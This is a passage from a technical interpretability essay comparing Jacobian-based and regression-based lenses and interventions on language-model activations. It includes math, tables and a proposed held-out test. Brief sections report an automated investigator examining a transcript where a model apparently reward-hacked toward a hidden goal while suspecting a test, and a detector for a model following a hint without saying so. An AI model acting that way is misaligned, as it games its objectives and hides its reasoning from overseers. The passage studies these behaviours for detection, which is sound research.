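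Although the formula looks like a comparison of averages, it is a least-squares regression. Let $q_w$ be 1 for passages that lead up to $w$ and 0 for the rest, and let $p_w$ be the share of passages that lead up to $w$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(q_w, h) = p_w\,(\mu_w - \mu)^\top,$$

so the regression slope of $q_w$ on $h$ is $p_w(\mu_w - \mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}$. With $\lambda = 0$, that is the template multiplied by $p_w$. The template lens therefore uses squared error and no constant, which removes two of the three differences that complicate the comparison with the tuned lens.

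Stein's identity connects the templates to the J-lens. If activations were normally distributed and the probability of saying $w$ depended only on $h$, the regression slope would equal the average gradient of that probability. Gurnee and colleagues point out that neither condition holds exactly, and the two failures correspond to the non-Gaussian and correlated-context terms of $W - J$. This gradient also differs from the J-lens gradient because it starts from the output probability instead of the final residual stream and covers only the next word.

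Both lenses were tested on 126 two-step prompts whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, by counting how often the concept reached the top ten. The J-lens did well on single tokens and much worse as the concepts got longer. For "photosynthesis", for instance, the best it could show was "phot". The template lens did about equally well at every length. It was slightly behind the J-lens on single-token concepts, the only fair comparison, but modestly ahead on the 50 single-token prompts of an earlier test.

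A regression can therefore recover intermediate concepts about as well as a derivative, which is strong evidence that regression alone doesn't explain the tuned lens's poor scores. However, the template lens selects from a list of 12,700 words. If the J-lens had to rank a larger vocabulary, its top ten was harder for a concept to reach.

In early layers, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does. This also gives Nanda's argument some support, because we would expect skipping if regression picks up the results of later processing. Skipping in some layers may not lower the score much, as long as the concept still appears in others.

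The template lens has practical drawbacks too. In a set of conversations, the model's next word was among the top ten templates at the final layer only 67% of the time. A few words also rank near the top on many unrelated texts, and Gurnee and colleagues filter them out. Each template takes a few hundred forward passes, so the full list takes several million. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes an open version for Qwen3.6-27B that covers 13,174 words and phrases, including "ice cream" and "New Zealand".

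### Jacobians and regression for a single relation

The second comparison is older and covers a narrower task. Hernandez and colleagues, in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), looked for affine maps that take a subject to its object under one relation, such as from a musician to an instrument. Their map has the form

$$\hat o = \beta\,J_r\,s + b,$$

where $s$ is the state for the subject, $\hat o$ the predicted state for the object, and $J_r$ the Jacobian averaged over a few examples of the relation. They set it against a linear regression fitted to equally few examples, and the Jacobian version reproduced the model's answers more often.

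With so little data, this result reflects the sample size more than the two maps. A regression on a handful of examples can estimate the slope only in the few directions in which those examples differ, while even a single Jacobian contains the slope in every direction. With plenty of examples, no affine map could have lower squared error than the regression, though the regression might still match fewer of the model's answers. The result is a good reason to use derivatives when examples are scarce.

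The factor $\beta$ is more informative. Hernandez and colleagues needed it to enlarge the slope because the averaged Jacobian understated how much the object changes from one subject to another. Replacing one musician with another is a large change, and derivatives miss part of its effect if the model stores facts in a switch-like way. Correlated context could also lead to an understated slope, since other positions in the prompt may carry information about the subject.

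The J-lens doesn't need such a scaling factor for its rankings, because the final normalisation removes any common scale. In the formula of Hernandez and colleagues, the scale matters because of the constant $b$. If the slope is too small, $b$ dominates and the predictions for all subjects cluster around the average object.

### GPT-2 and other open models

The J-lens does not work well everywhere. A replication attempt on GPT-2 tested how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers, and at the one layer where it did better, the median ranks were 220 and 221, too close to matter. Fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made no real difference.

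Most of this agrees with the results on Claude, where the J-lens is also the worst predictor of the next token through most of the network. The replication did not test intermediate concepts, so it does not contradict the finding that matters most to users of the lens. GPT-2 is also a favourable case for the logit lens, as Belrose and colleagues had noted.

A second test in the same replication is harder to dismiss because it should favor the J-lens, which averages over later positions. The test scored the lenses on the next five tokens of the text. From layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens gave those tokens log-probabilities 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, or probabilities thousands of times smaller. On GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the first token to 7.3 for the fifth. Averaging over later positions evidently does not make the J-lens a good predictor of upcoming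 tokens, at least in small models.

The replication also shows that a rank score can easily mislead. When the researcher kept only the largest 1% of the entries of $J$, the J-lens scored best at 7 of 11 layers. But its top tokens across all 60 prompts included only nine different ones, all generic filler such as commas and spaces. Frequent tokens are often the correct next token, so a lens can score well on next-token rank without reading anything from the state.

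Results on larger open models look more like those on Claude. *J-Space* (2026) applies both lenses to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it. In the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. The concept appears about five layers earlier in the J-lens, but this is only one prompt, and the concept appears in the logit lens too.

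Nanda and two of his students reproduced several of the Claude findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. They also found that when the model processes an ambiguous line such as "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break, the J-lens shows Chinese tokens for "what does it mean", and shortly afterwards "song" or "poem". These tokens are much rarer in encyclopedia articles. They may be part of how the model identifies the type of text, although they could also be a by-product of the ambiguity.

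Gemma 3 4B has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 medium, so size may be part of the explanation. A small model may compute few intermediate concepts for a lens to find. But the models also differ in age, design and training data, and the tests differ too. Running the six prompt sets on models of several sizes from one family would be more informative than another test of next-token rank.

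### Reading a state without knowing the answer

In all the tests of intermediate concepts, the researchers knew what to look for, but someone investigating a model's strange behavior usually doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues tested this harder case by giving J-lens readouts to an automated investigator built on Claude Opus 4.6. The investigator had to judge 18 claims about what the same model had been thinking in six transcripts, and could request the top 25 tokens at any position, from one fixed layer.

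They compared the J-lens investigator with investigators that used sparse autoencoders or *natural-language autoencoders*, which describe a state in sentences. On four of the six transcripts, the J-lens did about as well as the natural-language descriptions. On the other two it scored much lower, with 4.5 out of 10 against 10.0 in a case of reward hacking, and 6.0 against 9.9 where the model unexpectedly switched to Russian. The correct answers came from earlier work with natural-language autoencoders, so the comparison favours that method.

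The reward-hacking case illustrates a general limit of single-token readouts. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", but no single token expresses the claim that the model had achieved a hidden goal and suspected a test. The investigator judged the evidence suggestive but inconclusive.

Even a readout that contains the right information may add little to what the text already shows. In a pre-registered test on Qwen2.5-7B, a detector based on the J-lens tried to identify when the model had followed a hint without saying so. It scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method that only counted words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin set in advance.

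## Using the maps to predict the effect of an intervention

A lens can show a concept that the model has computed but doesn't use, so a good readout doesn't prove that the concept's direction influences the answer. To test this directly, experimenters change the state along that direction and measure the output. They use the maps both to choose the direction and to predict the effect of the change. $J$ is guaranteed to predict better only when the change is small and the same in every context, and many published interventions use large changes that vary with context.

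### Adding, removing and exchanging directions

Steering adds the same vector $\alpha v$ in every context. For small $\alpha$, the average change in the later state is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(h+\alpha v,\,c) - F(h,c)\big] \approx \alpha J v.$$

For a small push $\alpha v$, the average change in the output is approximately $\alpha J v$, by the definition of $J$, whatever the distribution of the activations. The regression predicts $\alpha W v$, which differs by $\alpha (W - J)v$. Its prediction is therefore accurate for small pushes only if the non-Gaussian term and the correlated-context term are both small along $v$ or happen to cancel.

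$J$ also solves a least-squares problem, but a different one from $W$. *First-Order Steering* (2026) shows that the mean of the Jacobians of many inputs is the matrix with the smallest mean squared distance to them. Its Jacobians are with respect to the strength of small trained changes to the weights, but the algebra is the same for the residual stream. $J$ is therefore the fixed matrix that predicts the first-order response to a push with the smallest average squared error, while the fit with $W$ is the best affine map, by the same measure, for predicting the later state.

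Removing a direction is more complicated, because the amount removed depends on the state. If $v$ has length 1 and $z = v^\top h$ is the state's component along it, the edit is $-zv$. Its average first-order effect is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[z\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}v\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}[z]\,Jv \;-\; \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(z,\ \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}v\right).$$

Guo and colleagues call the second part the edit-gradient covariance. Suppose a concept is present in 10% of contexts with strength 10, and the later layers respond to it with a slope of 1 in those contexts and 0 in the rest. The average strength is 1 and the average slope is 0.1, so $J$ predicts that removing the concept lowers the output by 0.1 on average. The actual average drop is 1. For features that are rarely active, as most learned features are, the omitted covariance can be larger than the part $J$ captures.

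An exchange replaces one concept with another. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers take the lens vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$ of a source and a target token, find the state's coordinates $c_s$ and $c_t$ along them, and swap the two coordinates. Everything perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. Written out, the new state is

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s).$$

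So an exchange adds a multiple of $v_t - v_s$ to the state, where the multiplier is the source coordinate minus the target coordinate. If the source coordinate is 5 and the target coordinate is 1, the state moves by $4(v_t - v_s)$, and if the two are equal, it does not move.

That formula helps explain why concept swaps had mixed results. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number word for another in prompts that asked for a fact about it, such as a country's capital. The answer for the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the edit. The failures were concentrated in trials where the source concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap, so many of those edits were presumably small.

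### Which lens has the most effective directions

Gurnee and colleagues also ran interventions with the directions of all three lenses. In the removal test, they zeroed the state's component along each lens's vector for a known intermediate concept and measured the KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. The paper's text describes removal at the readout position, but the chart's caption describes removal at all positions.

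The exchange test swapped the intermediate concept for another and measured how often the model's top token became the answer that the new concept implies. Swaps using J-lens vectors succeeded substantially more often than swaps using the other two kinds at all three model sizes. On a set of 50 two-step questions, J-lens swaps succeeded 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For instance, when the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

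Both tests compare $J$ with two other lenses, but neither included a least-squares $W$, so they don't show how derivatives compare with regression. The removal test also doesn't seem to control for the size of the edits. If states have larger components along J-lens vectors than along the others, removing those components changes the states more, which would explain part of the factor of two.

A more basic objection is that J-lens vectors are certain to do best on any test of how well a small push along a token's vector promotes that token, averaged over the contexts used to compute $J$. A token's J-lens vector is $J^\top w$, where $w$ is the token's row of the unembedding. To first order, a push $v$ changes the token's score before normalisation by $w^\top J v$ on average. Among pushes of a given length, this change is largest when $v$ points along $J^\top w$. For example, let $J$ be a diagonal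 matrix with entries 3 and 1, and let $w$ be $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$. A push of length 1 along $w$, the logit-lens vector, raises the score by 2. A push of the same length along the J-lens vector raises it by 2.24, the maximum for any direction. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some link between J-lens vectors and the model's output exists by construction.

This objection applies less to the two-step questions, because the vector for "ant" is built to promote "ant" and not "6". It would still apply if the vector for "ant" happened to contain some of the vector for "6". To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network. If they had worked through a trace of the answer, they should have taken effect at the same depth as swaps of the answer.

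Some of the advantage may still come from how the J-lens vectors are constructed. Ostrow and colleagues write each one as a mixture of the input directions of $J$, weighted by the singular values of $J$. The vectors therefore tend to favour directions to which the model responds strongly on average, and a change along them could disturb many outputs, not only the relevant one. This matters more for the removal test than for the swap test, because KL divergence counts any change in the output, whereas a successful swap has to produce one particular answer. J-lens vectors of unrelated words would be a good control. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) has a similar protocol for steering in general, which compares each candidate direction with 100 random directions of the same length and ten directions made from irrelevant pairs of tokens.

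### Splitting a concept vector

Besides using J-lens vectors, a common way to get a direction for a concept is to average the model's states where the concept is present and subtract an average over other concepts. Gurnee and colleagues took such vectors from the moment before Claude answers a request to talk about a concept, and split each one into an approximation and a remainder. The approximation is the best they found using 16 J-lens vectors with positive weights, and it accounts for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

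They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. As before, they swapped the item for another, but this time along either the J-lens part or the remainder, with all edits scaled to the same size. The new item appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials with the J-lens part, 5% with the remainder, and 88% with pure J-lens vectors.

A second experiment used two-step questions. The researchers made a vector for each intermediate concept by averaging states over prompts that imply the concept in different ways. They then split that vector into a component built from 25 J-lens vectors, which held 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Here a trial counted as a success only if the new answer ranked first.

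| What was exchanged | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-lens part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers kept the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values in all positions and layers, so that later layers could not write the new concept back into them. This removed most of the remainder's effect. The remainder therefore influences the answer to a two-step question mainly by changing the J-lens coordinates in later layers.

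The objection about construction applies fully to the first experiment. This kind of approximation leaves a remainder nearly perpendicular to the J-lens vectors it used. If the concept's own token is among the 16, as it probably is, then $w^\top J$ times the remainder is close to zero, so $J$ predicts almost no average effect on that token. The 5% result is useful because it confirms that the prediction also holds for large edits, but a high number would have been surprising.

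The edits are all scaled to the same size. The J-lens part has 6.5% of the variance, or about a quarter of the concept vector's length, so scaling enlarges it almost fourfold but hardly changes the remainder. The result therefore shows that the J-lens part is far more effective per unit of length, but not that it would produce most of the effect if one added the original concept vector unchanged. The second experiment is better evidence that the J-lens part matters for reasoning, because the answer is a different word from the concept and the way the remainder is constructed doesn't rule out an effect on that answer.

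### Where the averaged Jacobian stops working

The most obvious problem is with large pushes, where normalisation alone is enough to make the prediction wrong. Suppose a state has length 10 and we add a perpendicular push of length $s$. After the next layer divides its input by the new length, the component along the push is $s/\sqrt{100 + s^2}$, while the derivative predicts $s/10$.

| Push | Actual component | Predicted from the derivative |
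|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0995 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.981 | 5 |

Guo and colleagues tested how well the average gradient predicts the effect of pushes of different sizes in the four models of their regression study. They pushed the last position's state along the directions of sparse-autoencoder features. For pushes of a quarter of a standard deviation of the feature's score, the median ratio between the measured response per unit of push and the average gradient was between 1.000 and 1.001 across the models. For pushes as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the gradient still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that size, the prediction was wrong by more than half its own magnitude for most features.

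These averages cover small groups of prompts with the same task, answer and length. A $J$ averaged over a broad corpus covers much more varied contexts, so it is likely to be less accurate in any one of them, even for tiny pushes.

Saturation also limits $J$, as in the earlier tanh example, where the derivative was almost zero on both sides of a switch. Replacing one concept with another can flip such a switch. $W$ may predict the resulting change better because it is fitted to differences between ordinary states, provided those differences do not come mostly from the context.

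The remaining problem is that the same edit can have different effects in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages, each in a recognisable language, and swapped the language's J-lens vector for another's throughout the question that followed. When the question asked for a famous author in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the model kept writing in Spanish despite the swap. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in both cases, so the readout did not indicate that the effects would differ. A single matrix predicts the same response to the same edit in both cases, so it can't be right for both.

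Using each context's own Jacobian helps some interventions but not others. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) steers language models that receive images through an added adapter, by pushing the states at an object's image tokens along the J-lens direction of a target word. The standard direction is an average over 23 images. Directions computed for a single image or position made steering stronger where it already worked but did not make it work where it had failed, so averaging can't be the only reason for those failures. On some combinations built from Qwen models, the directions gave correct readouts, but no size of push changed the output.

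For small interventions in one known context, the local derivative is the better choice. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) finds that gradients from an unmodified run predict the measured change in the difference between two token scores, as long as the intervention is small. One backward pass can then give predictions for every direction, without a separate experiment for each.

### Regression directions that decode but do not steer

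In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested interventions that use a direction found by regression. They regressed a known quantity on the model's state (a *linear probe*) and used the fitted weights as the direction. These weights are closely related to $W$. If the quantity is a token's final score before normalisation, $w^\top y$, the weights are $W^\top w$, which is the lens vector with $W$ in place of $J$.

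Their main test used Llama 2 7B and people's birth years. They took the layer-8 state at the end of each of 8,000 names, in prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19", and regressed the birth year on it with and without a ridge penalty, which gave two directions. To test a direction, they replaced the component of one person's state along it with the component from another person's state. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its predicted decade should move to the second person's. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which trained a third direction by gradient descent on the results of such exchanges.

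| Direction | Decoding error | Error after the exchange | Variance of states along it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| Regression, ridge penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Trained on exchanges | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The decoding error is the mean squared error for the standardised year, and the error after the exchange is in squared decades. Without any exchange, the second error is 13.7, so exchanging along the unpenalised direction had practically no effect. The ridge penalty almost halved the error and reduced the angle between the direction and the trained one from 85° to 26°.

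The cause is the noise that regression picks up in directions where activations barely vary. Along one principal direction of the activations, the fitted weight is

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{covariance with the year}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}.$$

A tiny variance therefore turns even a chance covariance into a large weight. Compare a direction that the model might really use with a quiet, irrelevant one, with the year scaled to variance 1 and $\lambda = 10^4$, the best penalty in the test:

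| | Variance | Covariance | Weight, no penalty | Weight, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.076 |
| Irrelevant | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Without the penalty, the irrelevant direction gets eleven times the weight of the relevant one. With it, the relevant direction gets the larger weight, and its slope shrinks by only a quarter. Shrinkage in low-variance directions was a drawback earlier because it hid true slopes, but it is useful here because we use the fitted weights to choose the direction of the intervention.

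Testing the regression on new data reveals the problem on Llama, where the unpenalised fit had a larger held-out error than the ridge fit, 0.38 against 0.28. It does not reveal the problem in Emneby and colleagues' other test, a small transformer that predicts a random process with three hidden states. The correct belief about the hidden state can be computed there, and the data include every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, so there is no sampling noise. The unpenalised fit decoded that belief about 40 times more accurately than the ridge fit that steered best, but its steering error was about 110 times larger. It was also the better decoder on held-out sequences, and still useless for steering. Quiet directions can evidently carry real, repeatable information about a quantity that the network does not read from them.

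Emneby and colleagues therefore choose the penalty based on the results of interventions. As the penalty increases, the steering error falls and then rises. A very large penalty makes the direction proportional to the covariance between the state and the target, which was not the best direction in the Llama test either. The best direction for birth years had a variance of 3.8 and largely ignored the strongest principal component, whose variance was 25,570, so the penalty does not simply select the noisiest direction.

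The tests are less conclusive about whether the unpenalised directions have any effect on the model. An exchange moves a state only as far as two people naturally differ along the direction. Judging by the variances in the table, that distance was about 13 times shorter for the unpenalised direction than for the ridge one. A much larger push might have had some effect. The short distance doesn't weaken the claim that the regression misestimates the effect of its own direction, since its fitted weights imply that the small exchange should have been enough.

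The evidence on language models comes from one model, one layer and one attribute, and Emneby and colleagues chose and scored the ridge penalty on the same prompts. Choosing among only about a dozen penalties is unlikely to explain an improvement from 13.7 to 7.1. The result also concerns pushes along a direction chosen by regression. Whether $Wv$ predicts the effect of a push along some other direction $v$ is a separate question, and if activations vary a lot along $v$, noise in the directions where they vary little hardly affects that prediction.

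### When recorded activations settle the question

More data would reduce the sampling noise but would not remove the limit that Guo and colleagues proved in October 2026. If the average edit lies outside the span of the differences between recorded states, the records are compatible with a first-order effect of any size and either sign.

Recorded states and outputs are enough to predict the effects of some interventions. If an experiment replaces all the states at a layer with those of another recorded prompt of the same length, the model will produce the second prompt's output, which is already known. If $F$ is affine and the intervention adds a combination of differences between recorded states, the effect can be calculated from the recorded outputs. Adding a steering vector usually meets neither condition.

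In the four models tested, when features were selected by the size of their regression slopes, the measured response to a small push along their directions was a median of 0.25% to 0.76% of the slope. When single features were set to zero, gradients gave the right sign for the effect in 91–97% of cases, and the regression did in 17–35%.

Predictions of zero count as wrong, so a rate below 50% does not necessarily mean the predictions are worse than guessing. The regression used only the last position, and it essentially could not detect about a third of the features in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, nearly always because they are never active there. A regression with access to all positions would avoid this particular failure. Averaging the feature scores over positions made most of these features detectable, but the slopes still overstated the effects in aggregate.

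The choice of method also changes which features one would pick. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues identified the feature with the largest measured response to a push the size of its highest activation. The gradient ranked that feature first in 16 cases, an importance score based on recorded activations in 3, and the regression slope in 1. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature with the highest importance score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, with an edit a quarter as large. They chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it does not show how common the problem is.

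### A test on held-out directions

Anyone with access to a model's weights can check directly whether $J$, $W$ or the identity predicts interventions best at the sizes they care about:

1. Fit $J$ and $W$ on one set of texts, with the same source layer, target layer and single target position.
2. Take new texts and choose directions that played no part in the fit. Include differences between pairs of ordinary states, the steering vectors one plans to use, and random directions as a control.
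3. Choose several sizes, for example 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the average length of the states.
4. For each text, direction and size, run the later layers with and without the push, and record the actual change $\Delta = F(h + \alpha v, c) - F(h, c)$.
5. Compare it with $\alpha J v$, $\alpha W v$ and $\alpha v$.

The constants of the affine maps cancel, so only the matrices matter. A convenient score for a matrix $M$ is

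$$\frac{\sum \lVert \Delta - \alpha M v\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \Delta\rVert^2},$$

which is 0 for perfect predictions and 1 for predicting no change at all. It needs computing separately for each size and type of direction, because the largest pushes would otherwise dominate the sums.

Suppose a push changes one output coordinate by 3 in one text and by 1 in another. Suppose also that, in both texts, $J$ predicts a change of 2, $W$ predicts 4 and the identity predicts 1. The sum of the squared actual changes is 10.

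| Map | Squared errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $J$ | 1 + 1 | 0.2 |
| $W$ | 1 + 9 | 1.0 |
| Identity | 4 + 0 | 0.4 |

No fixed matrix can score below 0.2 here, because the two texts respond differently and any fixed matrix gives them the same prediction. This floor is worth reporting with the scores. Replacing $\alpha M v$ with the average change for that direction and size gives the floor. If $J$'s score is close to it, a better average won't help, and only a map that depends on the context can improve the prediction. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses a simpler measure of how much the responses vary, the average cosine similarity between the change on each input and the mean change over the dataset.

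At the smallest push size, $J$ should reach the floor, apart from sampling error and differences between the two sets of texts. If it does much worse, the most likely cause is a mistake in the computation or a push so small that rounding error dominates the result. The comparisons at larger sizes are the informative ones, because $J$ is not guaranteed to predict best there. For $W$, it makes sense to try several ridge penalties and choose one using a separate set of directions.

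The test takes much less compute than fitting $J$. With 100 texts, 50 directions and four sizes, it needs 20,000 runs of the later layers, while the standard recipe for fitting $J$ needs about four million backward passes at $d = 4{,}096$.

The comparison should include the identity map as a baseline. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores how well a concept can be read with the unembedding alone, which is equivalent to using the identity as the map between layers. It finds that a higher score predicts stronger steering across 24 families of concepts. In the Gemma and OLMo models it tested, steering worked only at late layers, where the score was above zero. The identity map gives no sensible prediction for a target at a later position, so the baseline there should be no change.

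Several studies have carried out parts of this test. Guo and colleagues come closest. They score both gradients and regression slopes against the measured effects of pushes, but they do so for one output number and one feature at a time, not for whole matrices, and they do not include the identity map. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* checks only the Jacobian of a single layer. *Activation Transport Operators* (2025) fits affine maps between layers by penalised regression and tests them by restoring a feature at the later layer from its predicted value. This is a stricter test than explained variance because the rest of the model runs on the predicted value. But the prediction starts from an unmodified state, so a map could pass by using the correlation between the state and its context and still be wrong about the effect of pushing the state alone.
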